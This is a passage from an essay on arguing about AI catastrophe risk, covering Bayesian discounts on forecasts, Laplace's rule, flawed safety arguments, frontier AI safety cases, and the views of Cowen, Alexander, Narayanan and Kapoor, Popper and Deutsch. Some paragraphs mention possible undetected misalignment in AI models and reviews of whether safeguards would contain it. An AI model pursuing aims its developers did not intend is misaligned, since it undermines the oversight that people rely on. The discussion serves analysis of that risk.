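Other arguments rely on an unstated forecast. Suppose B says only that warnings about AI are worthless, and therefore stops worrying. If the warnings are worthless, their likelihood ratio is 1, like that of the builder's misdirected text about the cabinets. Under the odds rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003), this leaves the prior unchanged, whether it started at 5% (odds of 1:19) or 0.1% (odds of 1:999).

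So B's reason to relax comes entirely from having started with a low prior, which is itself a forecast. B needs separate support for that prior, and A can fairly ask why B's rule doesn't apply to that support too.

People start with very different estimates of the risk from AI. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, suspects that some worried people start not far from 50%. They ask, "How would the world look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone?", as if lowering the figure required evidence. Garfinkel starts with a low figure and wants arguments for raising it. He also thinks that someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it something like 10%, and should expect that understanding it better would probably lower that figure. Climate models and historical records have helped people understand climate change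 somewhat better, but there is much less evidence about AI. If B persuades such a person that nobody can say anything useful about AI, the person stays at 10%.

### Which forecasts the discount covers

Suppose B's premise is about a track record instead. People have issued 200 warnings of disaster from new technologies, say, and two came true. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that the next case will be a success, given *s* successes in *n* past cases:

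(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The additions have the same effect as observing one extra success and one extra failure, so a run of failures never brings the estimate to zero. If a warning that comes true counts as a success, the rule gives the next warning a 3/202 chance of coming true, or about 1.5%.

B is forecasting too, as A might object, but this doesn't undermine B's argument, because B's premise is that *warnings* usually fail, and B is denying one. The record that counts against A's warning also supports B's forecast. Anyone who had denied all 200 warnings would have been right 198 times, and by Laplace's rule the next denial has a 199/202 chance of being right, or about 98.5%.

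A has better replies. One is to dispute the count, since people disagree about which past warnings belong in it. Another is to point out that Laplace's rule is for someone who knows only the count. Laplace used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow after 5,000 years of sunrises, then noted that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Someone with specific knowledge about AI may likewise have good reason to depart from 1.5%, in either direction.

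A can also accept the 1.5% and point out that it is about 150,000 times the rate of one in ten million that Price proposed as a crude ceiling on acceptable risk. If all 200 warnings had failed, the rule would still give 1/202, or about 0.5%, and reaching Price's ceiling would take about ten million failed warnings. A record like this supports the claim that the event probably won't happen, which is much weaker than the claim that there's nothing to worry about.

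B might try a broader premise, that forecasts about AI are usually wrong, whatever they predict. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, a forecast and its denial can't both be usually wrong, because exactly one of them is right each time. If the warnings are right 10% of the time, the denials are right 90% of the time. Most forecasters can still be wrong if most of them make the same prediction. When 90 people out of 100 predict a flood that never comes, 90% of the forecasts are wrong, but the ten people who predicted no flood are right.

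Questions with many possible answers are different. Suppose a breakthrough is certain to arrive in one of the ten years from 2031 to 2040, and ten people each name a different year. Nine of them will be wrong, and if nobody has any insight, each has a 10% chance of being right. The claim that forecasts of dates are usually wrong then applies to all ten forecasts, including the cautious forecast of 2040. But the claim that the breakthrough won't arrive in 2031 has a 90% chance of being right.

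It therefore matters how specific the arguer's own forecast is. The denial "AI won't cause a catastrophe" comes true in a great many possible futures, while "Progress will stall next year and the big AI companies will fail by 2029" comes true in very few. If a critic points out how badly detailed forecasts have done and then makes the second forecast, the criticism applies to that forecast too.

### Partial discounts

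People who have thought about AI forecasts usually think they deserve limited trust, and few would call them worthless. If the forecasts deserve limited trust, the argument loses only part of its force.

Suppose a columnist holds that reasoning about the long-range future of AI is sound only one time in five, and then reasons that the risk of catastrophe is 1%. A reader who accepts the columnist's premise should give this reasoning a trust of 0.2. If the reasoning turned out to be unsound, the reader would put the risk at 10%. The reader should mix the two figures, much as Connie mixed her two rules:

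0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

With full trust, the column would have lowered the reader's figure by nine percentage points, from 10% to 1%. It actually lowers it by 1.8 points, which is a fifth of nine. The argument keeps a share of its force equal to the trust it deserves:

| Trust in the argument for 1% | Reader's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
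| 1 | 1% |

The columnist's argument gives readers some reason to worry less, so it does not refute itself. But a columnist who tells readers that the risk is 1% is claiming far more than the premises support.

This calculation assumes that if the argument fails, the reader goes back to 10%. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* defends that assumption with an election example. A model built from polls gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A person who knew nothing else about the election would start at 50%, and only good information can move them away from there. Any doubt about the model should therefore pull them back towards 50%, even if a mistake in it is as likely to have made the figure too low as too high.

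Trust in an argument therefore limits how far it can lower a risk estimate. An argument that deserves 99% trust can cut a risk to no lower than a hundredth of its previous value, even if it concludes that the risk is zero. With 20% trust, such an argument can only bring a 10% risk down to 8%. The essay makes an exception for lotteries. Someone who gives Bob one chance in a billion of winning a lottery with a billion players needn't raise that figure in case they have misunderstood how lotteries work, because the prior for any one player was already one in a billion.

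### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors have really estimated the chance of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound", with a bar for "given that" and ¬ for "not". Then:

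P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

If the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The report's estimate is one in a billion, so a reader should take the risk to be about a thousand times what the report says. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

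One chance in a thousand of error is probably generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had ignored reactions in one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculations, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric.

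Their main case is particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, used an argument with about thirty steps to put one such risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. After correcting for it, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

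The authors calculated how small the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would have to be. If the most anyone should accept is 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake the risk must be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

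Their case is weakest here, because the whole result depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. A physicist could say that the chance was minuscule before anyone wrote a safety report, since most experiments plainly don't destroy planets, and that a flaw in the report would only take us back to that figure. That may well be right, but the physicist's conclusion then depends on a low prior, as B's did, and that prior also needs support.

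Uncertainty can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. A very high estimate has much more room to fall. If somebody argues that AI is 99% certain to cause a catastrophe, a reader who gives the argument a trust of 0.2 and would otherwise say 10% should end up at about 28%.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could ever establish that anything is safe. One reply is that independent arguments reduce the doubt. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. The physicists who studied black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge. They also argued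 that black holes that lasted and shed their charge would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The authors then apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The report's one in a billion would then become:

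0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

A reader who is 90% sure that the paper is mistaken should still raise the report's estimate about a hundredfold. The paper's warning that arguments can be flawed also applies to the paper itself, but the warning keeps most of its practical effect.

AI companies now write reports of this kind about their own systems. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in this part, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events, but note that several separate arguments for the same claim might support it better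 than one long chain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses some backups of this sort. One of its eight main claims about misalignment (roughly, AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Another is that even if it exists, the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm.

Doubts about the reasoning behind an estimate change low estimates by a much larger proportion than high ones. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk from AI at 0.12%. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that this group's reasoning is flawed, and who would put the risk at 10% if it were, should arrive at about 1.1%, which is nine times as high as the group's figure. The concerned group put the risk at 20%. A reader with the same doubts about that group's reasoning,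 who would put the risk at 0.1% if it were flawed, should arrive at about 18%. The sceptical figure therefore takes much more confidence to sustain, though this doesn't show that the concerned group is right.

### Borrowed premises and dispensable forecasts

Suppose A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but has argued, about another technology, that a new warning deserves no more credence than past warnings have earned. B can reply, "By your own rule, you should say 1.5%, because 2 of 200 past warnings came true." B doesn't have to accept the rule to make this reply, which works whether B thinks the risk is 0.01% or 50%, as long as B doesn't go on to adopt the 1.5%. A must then give up either the 10% or the rule.

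One can test whether a conclusion depends on a forecast by varying the probability and seeing whether the conclusion changes. For example, "A should publish the reasoning behind that 10%" is equally sensible whether the true risk is 0.01% or 20%. Someone who argues for this and adds that AI will be fine anyway can drop that prediction without weakening the argument.

Decisions about precautions usually fail this check. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of £1 billion. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. Anyone who recommends against the precaution because it isn't worth the price is assuming the chance is lower than that. Saying "nobody knows" doesn't avoid the assumption, because doing nothing is also a choice, as Price points out.

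### Support and truth

The five questions test whether an argument supports its conclusion, but they can't show whether the conclusion is true. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment might have a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, but adds that an error wouldn't mean the collider was dangerous. For example, the correction to the American collider's safety argument lowered the estimated risk.

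The answers are also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them, and choosing those numbers takes judgment. Two careful people may disagree about whether an argument deserves a trust of 0.2 or 0.6, or whether 200 past warnings belong in the count, but they can at least use the arithmetic to find which number they disagree about.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is inadequate. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. This criticism left open whether the risk was low. When the company made its case again in August, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's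 Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, though it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for agreeing was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that reason will weaken as the models improve.

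## "Nobody can predict AI, so it will be fine"

B argues that the future of AI is radically uncertain, so no forecast of catastrophe deserves belief, and we can therefore carry on as if AI were safe. The last step works only for someone who starts out thinking catastrophe is unlikely.

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, calls a situation "default-success" if accidents in it are rare and "default-failure" if they are the norm. Modern aviation is default-success because, after decades of engineering and checklists, it often takes several separate failures to cause a disaster. A passenger who knows nothing about today's flight can therefore relax. Someone about to take off in the first aircraft an amateur has built knows just as little about how the flight will go, but has good reason to get out. People who don't know the details have reason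 to be reassured only if they already know that things of this kind usually go well.

Uncertainty can even be a reason for pessimism. Langosco is unsure what the first AI to surpass humans at scientific research will be like, and is more pessimistic as a result, because any safety plan that depends on specific assumptions about that system will probably fail.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a well-known version of the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", physically safe and without radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. Nobody foresaw that printing would lead to the scientific revolution, or to the books of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody foresaw what fire or fossil fuels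 would do. Cowen allows that people can predict the short-term effects, if imperfectly, but he thinks nobody is good at predicting the longer-term ones. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also says we should "take the plunge", since the old stability is ending anyway.

Cowen stops short of saying that it will be fine. He expects a great deal of bad disruption, calls extinction a distant possibility, and has funded some research on keeping AI systems aligned with what people want. But he also says the good will considerably outweigh the bad. This is the kind of forecast he says nobody is good at making, so readers who accept his premise should give it very little weight.

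Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. Alexander couldn't find a good argument in this, so he tried three ways of supplying the missing step.

Perhaps Cowen means that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, and that without strong evidence we should stick to that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, and nobody would conclude it was safe. For AI, people can find whatever base rate they like. If we class AI as a major invention, the base rate is zero, since there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone. If we class it as a more intelligent successor species, the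 base rate is very high, since Alexander counts about a dozen in human evolution and says that each one wiped out its predecessor. The second comparison is shaky because some of those species may have evolved into the next, but anyone who prefers the first still has to argue for it.

Perhaps Cowen means that there are so many possible futures, say a hundred, that extinction has only a 1% chance. By that reasoning, people could halve the risk from the starship by thinking of another hundred things the aliens might want.

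Or perhaps he means that an unproven danger should be treated as zero risk. Alexander compares this to the doctors who announced, early in the Covid pandemic, that there was no evidence the new virus could spread between people. Nobody had done the studies yet, and the virus turned out to spread that way.

Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 33%. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense sentence "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%, and that anyone who prefers another figure has to argue for it. But this rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios. A person who knows nothing can't give a 50% chance to extinction in each of 2040, 2041 and 2042, because humanity can only die out once. Total ignorance doesn't favour any particular number. Alexander's 33% therefore needs support just as much as Cowen's "distant possibility"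 does, although Alexander does state a number.

### Defending Cowen

A better defence of Cowen would start from his claims that every specific scenario is improbable and that earlier generations were right to accept their great inventions, even though they couldn't foresee what those inventions would do.

Any specific scenario is unlikely, but catastrophe covers many scenarios. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with a probability of 1%. If humanity dies out in two of them, the risk is 2%, and if it dies out in sixty, the risk is 60%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* that Cowen seems to presume that things work out in most scenarios. Mowshowitz presumes the opposite. He thinks that once the intelligence that matters is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible, and that one can see this even while rejecting many of the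 detailed scenarios. He needs an argument for that view, but Cowen can't refute it by showing that each scenario is unlikely, because it doesn't depend on any one of them.

The history of inventions does offer a reason to think that most of the possible futures are good. Cowen's defenders could argue that people have never been able to foresee the details, but big technologies have been worth having on balance, and AI will be too. That argument is consistent, since a friend can predict that a couple's marriage will be happy without predicting what will happen on any given day. But it is a forecast of how AI will turn out in the long run, so anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that such forecasts are impossible. And if Cowen's defenders can judge the overall outcome without knowing the details, so can Mowshowitz. The two sides then disagree only about whether AI resembles earlier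 technologies such as the printing press.

Cowen also has a reason to distrust gloomy forecasts in particular. Describing everything going "boom!" is easier than describing how a complicated world holds together, so people who argue about the future from scratch tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is plausible, and it doesn't count equally against cheerful forecasts. But it is only a reason to discount the pessimism that came from the arguing, which leaves people with the prior they started with. It also relies on the idea that destroying things is easier than creating them, which is a reason to be nervous about a powerful new technology.

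A reader's comment on Ngo (2023), *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, offers a kinder reading of Cowen. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can turn into calculated odds. On this reading, Cowen is saying that our civilisation has done well by being optimistic under such uncertainty and letting people act on their own judgement, so we should continue. This is advice about how to live rather than a forecast, but justifying it would require a reason to expect that what worked for printing will work for AI.

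Another commenter there points out that Knight didn't rule out estimates. He distinguished three kinds of probability: odds that follow from mathematics, as with dice; observed frequencies; and "estimates", which are all anyone can make when there is no valid way to group the cases. Alexander's 33% would be an estimate in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether a government should act on it.

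### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most careful argument that governments shouldn't act on such figures, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say people would ask for evidence if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and should also ask for it when someone predicts an AI catastrophe. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

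The forecaster could use induction from past cases, as a car insurer does. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which set of past accidents, or reference class, it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to group. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so, but they could still look at failed negotiations or at countries withdrawing from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. They say that AI has no reference class, but add that this is a matter of degree, which is easier to defend.

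A forecaster could also deduce the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use these to work out how frequency falls as energy rises and so estimate how often very large impacts occur. Data from nuclear tests and some physics then indicate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and nobody has an equation for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level machine would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this far less reliable than the asteroid model. The estimate also doesn't address whether people would lose control of the machine.

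That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the lowest quarter of the superforecasters' estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. Participants also had to explain their figures. One suggested explanation was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any better than anyone else's. They add that nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events, and that several biases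 probably inflate the estimates.

None of this commits them to thinking AI is safe. They describe their argument as an empirical one, that these particular forecasts are unreliable and lack justification, though in theory that could change. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as how AI will perform on a test or affect the economy, because people can check those and learn which forecasters to trust. They agreed with a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, that there was a 96% chance of machines matching humans before 2040. Their only complaint was that the question defined "matching humans" by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought gave policymakers very little information.

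The five questions therefore don't undermine their main argument, which is that these figures are too unreliable for policy. That argument would be just as sensible if the true risk were 20%, so it doesn't depend on a forecast that AI will be fine, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to worry less.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction looks vulnerable. A reader commented that uncertainty surely counts against both sides. The forecast could still be justified, because people can sometimes tell whether a measure will raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the death rate. But they need to give the sceptic an argument for their forecast too, and they put it off to a later essay.

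### The forecasters' reply

A product manager at Metaculus replied that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases like "highly likely" meant, their answers varied widely. The product manager accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of the same vagueness for calling the risk "negligible", but that isn't quite fair, because they wrote that governments should choose policies that help *even if* the risk is negligible.

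The reply also defends forecasting events that have no obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in the middle of that month, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unusual events can't be forecast. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the question was settled within three months and satellite photographs showed troops gathering at the border, while forecasters of extinction have no quick results or comparable evidence.

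Numbers are also supposed to show how people would change their minds. Suppose you put the risk from AI at one in a million and I put it at 10%. You think there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day, and I think there is an 80% chance. In the reply's example, the attack would raise your estimate to one in a thousand and mine only to 10.2%, because I was expecting it.

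The numbers in this example are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise your estimate to one in a thousand, the risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times your starting figure. You would have to raise your present estimate or admit that the attack would worry you less than you thought. Nobody could have caught this inconsistency if you had only said "very unlikely". But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so checking for consistency doesn't give Narayanan and Kapoor the evidence they asked for.

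### Three meanings of "nobody can predict AI"

A further comment on Ngo's post separates three things that people may mean when they say that nobody can predict AI.

Some people who say nobody can predict AI mean that the evidence is too weak to change their view. Cowen often seems to mean this. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he shared an interview in which, according to its description, he argues that the worriers need to make a more convincing case. In The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. This position is not self-undermining. It allows that better evidence could change his mind, and it leaves him at his prior, which other people can ask him to defend.

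Others mean that prediction has a demonstrable limit. For instance, even a superintelligent machine with perfect data about a single moment couldn't predict the path of a pinball beyond a certain number of bounces. A limit like this applies to everyone, so someone who cites it can't go on to say where the ball will be after fifty bounces. But it doesn't rule out every prediction about the ball. Anyone can predict that it will end up down the drain if nobody touches the flippers.

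The last possible meaning is that the whole topic is beyond forecasting. Someone who says only this hasn't contradicted themselves, though we can ask how they know. If they add that AI will be fine, they make B's mistake of forecasting what they said nobody can forecast.

### Popper's argument

B could try a stronger argument, a proof. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had one, and published it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against historicism, the view, held by many Marxists, that history follows laws we can use to work out where it is going. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* lays out the steps of his argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. We can't scientifically predict how our knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Therefore we can't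 predict the future course of history.

Popper said his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought that most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

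Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key step in Popper's argument is true by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know all the answers in the exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer. The article accepts that the future will contain surprises, but because of past experience rather than logic. A future with surprises can still be partly predictable. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one.

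Popper's argument also depends on a forecast that new knowledge will keep changing history. This doesn't undermine the argument, because a person can be confident that there will be discoveries without knowing what they will be.

### Deutsch's forecasts

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has applied Popper's argument to AI. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he gives the example of somebody in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody could have known that it would lead to nuclear power. Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it doesn't. He accepts calculations of the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe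 in the next hundred years.

Deutsch made the same argument in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said the real probability of AI doom is unknowable because vast numbers of unknown forces will affect it. He also complained that anyone who names a figure has already lost the argument, since even one in a million is too high a chance of ending the human race. That may be a good reason not to name a figure in a debate, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

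Earlier in the same conversation, though, he had made several forecasts himself. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine creative in the way people are, was still "a very long time" away, because he saw no sign of it. He called the fear of AI doom a passing fad. The most likely disaster, he thought, would be a revolt by AGIs that people had enslaved, and he guessed we wouldn't make that mistake.

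Deutsch himself holds that AGI depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and Popper argues that we can't predict when somebody will acquire such knowledge. The example of nuclear power counts against Deutsch, because an observer in 1900 could have seen no sign of it and concluded that it was a very long time away, yet it arrived by the middle of the century. Deutsch can reasonably say that the AI systems he knows of lack something essential, but we can't infer from that how long the gap will last.

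Deutsch might answer that he was only guessing. When Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books that seemed to predict human immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch conceded that if he had worded it that way, it would be a prophecy, and he shouldn't have. He thought it would be acceptable to say that he expected it. If so, "I would guess" is acceptable too. But so is a guess that AGI will arrive in five years and a catastrophe will follow soon afterwards, and Popper's argument gives no reason to prefer Deutsch's guess.

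*AGI isn't close*, a prize competition essay, is a starker example of the problem. It draws on Popper and Deutsch to dismiss the common fears about AGI as "prophecy" and calls them unnecessary. But its title is a forecast about when people will make a discovery, which Popper said they couldn't predict.

Confidence that we will solve the problems AI creates has a similar problem. Pinker admires Deutsch's principle that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid it. The principle is compatible with Popper because it is conditional and doesn't promise that anyone will find the knowledge in time. Deutsch points out that every civilisation before our technological one ended, as did every other human species, and that a little more knowledge of things like hygiene or irrigation could have saved them.

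The principle may even be a reason for alarm. As *Wizards and prophets of AI* observes, the more confident people are that human intelligence can overcome any obstacle, the more they should worry about something non-human with the same ability. Deutsch answers that AGIs would be people, and that we already know how to bring up new people. He estimates that at most one child in 100 million or so becomes a serious danger to society, and thinks we could do better with AGIs if we took the task seriously. This is a reason to expect things to go well, but it relies on a base rate and on human children being the right reference class for AGIs, rather than on the future being unknowable.

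## "Predictions of doom have always failed"

A sceptic can argue that warnings about AI are probably wrong because they resemble past warnings about new technologies, which nearly always proved wrong. The sceptic can make this argument without claiming that the future is unknowable.

This argument takes an outside view, as the couple did when they asked their neighbours about late kitchens. It assumes the future is partly predictable, so it avoids B's mistake. But the couple had a short list of kitchens and could easily tell which had run late. People disagree about which past warnings to compare with those about AI, and about which of those past warnings failed.

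### From coffee to the apocalypse

Fears about coffee are a favourite example of failed predictions of doom. In December 1675 Charles II of England proclaimed that coffee houses had "produced very evil and dangerous effects" and announced a ban on them from January, according to a podcast transcript on Human Progress's website. In the October 2025 essay *The doomers were right*, algon33 reports that Yann LeCun, who invented some of the basic techniques of modern AI and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

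LeCun has also compared AI to the printing press. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he accepted that printing and the internet had helped people spread misinformation, but thought the benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with such risks. He called it "a big jump" to treat the risks as existential. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he still described fears of extinction as wrong and "extremely destructive". According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the same about predictions of a jobs apocalypse.

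In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman 2023), on the website of his firm, a16z. Andreessen writes that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and that AI has set off another. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic therefore doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he promises that AI will not destroy the world, and thinks it may bring the greatest economic boom of all time.

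The most developed version of the argument is *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry. He finds no widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation until the First World War, after which nearly every commentator worried that modern weapons would do so. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

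Landau-Taylor thinks these fears followed a pattern. Careful thinkers described something that would be catastrophic if it went far enough. Some of them then made a vivid but looser case that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists dropped the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse, the public lost interest. He expects the fear of AI to fit this pattern, but he writes that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. His main complaint about that fear is that people jump from claiming that a machine could exterminate humanity to claiming that one soon will.

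### How people choose the examples

In a reply to the coffee comparison on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander said he had often met this kind of argument. He always asks why AI isn't more like the cases where people worried and were right. He compares the coffee argument to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

How much an example proves depends on how someone found it. Suppose one person thinks that 90% of alarms about new technology are false, and another thinks that only 30% are. If a sceptic looks for a false alarm and finds one, such as the alarm about coffee, neither person learns anything about which estimate is right, because the search would have succeeded either way (the likelihood ratio is 1). But if the sceptic picked ten alarms at random and all ten proved false, that result would be about 59,000 times as probable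 on the first view as on the second (0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.3¹⁰).

Andreessen's evidence comes largely from the first kind of search. He refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past panics about technology, and an archive of panics can't show how often alarm was justified.

Alexander gives his own list of things people worried too little about: tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the rising tension in Europe before 1914. These examples refute the claim that people always worry too much, but they are weaker evidence for the credibility of alarms than they seem, as a simple table shows.

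| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread alarm | air raids on cities | cobalt bombs |
| Little alarm | tobacco, leaded petrol | ballpoint pens |

Judging how much to trust a widespread alarm requires comparing the two entries in the top row. Tobacco is in the bottom row, so it shows that a lack of alarm doesn't prove something is safe. It would be evidence for trusting alarms only if the list also included warnings that few people heeded at the time. But the list would then also need every ignored warning about something harmless, and there must be a great many of those. Neither Alexander nor Andreessen has tried to count them.

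Alexander thinks a proper count may be impossible, and he notes that people on his own side sometimes argue from a single striking case too.

### Warnings that were partly right

Even the coffee example is doubtful. Alexander points out that the authorities feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

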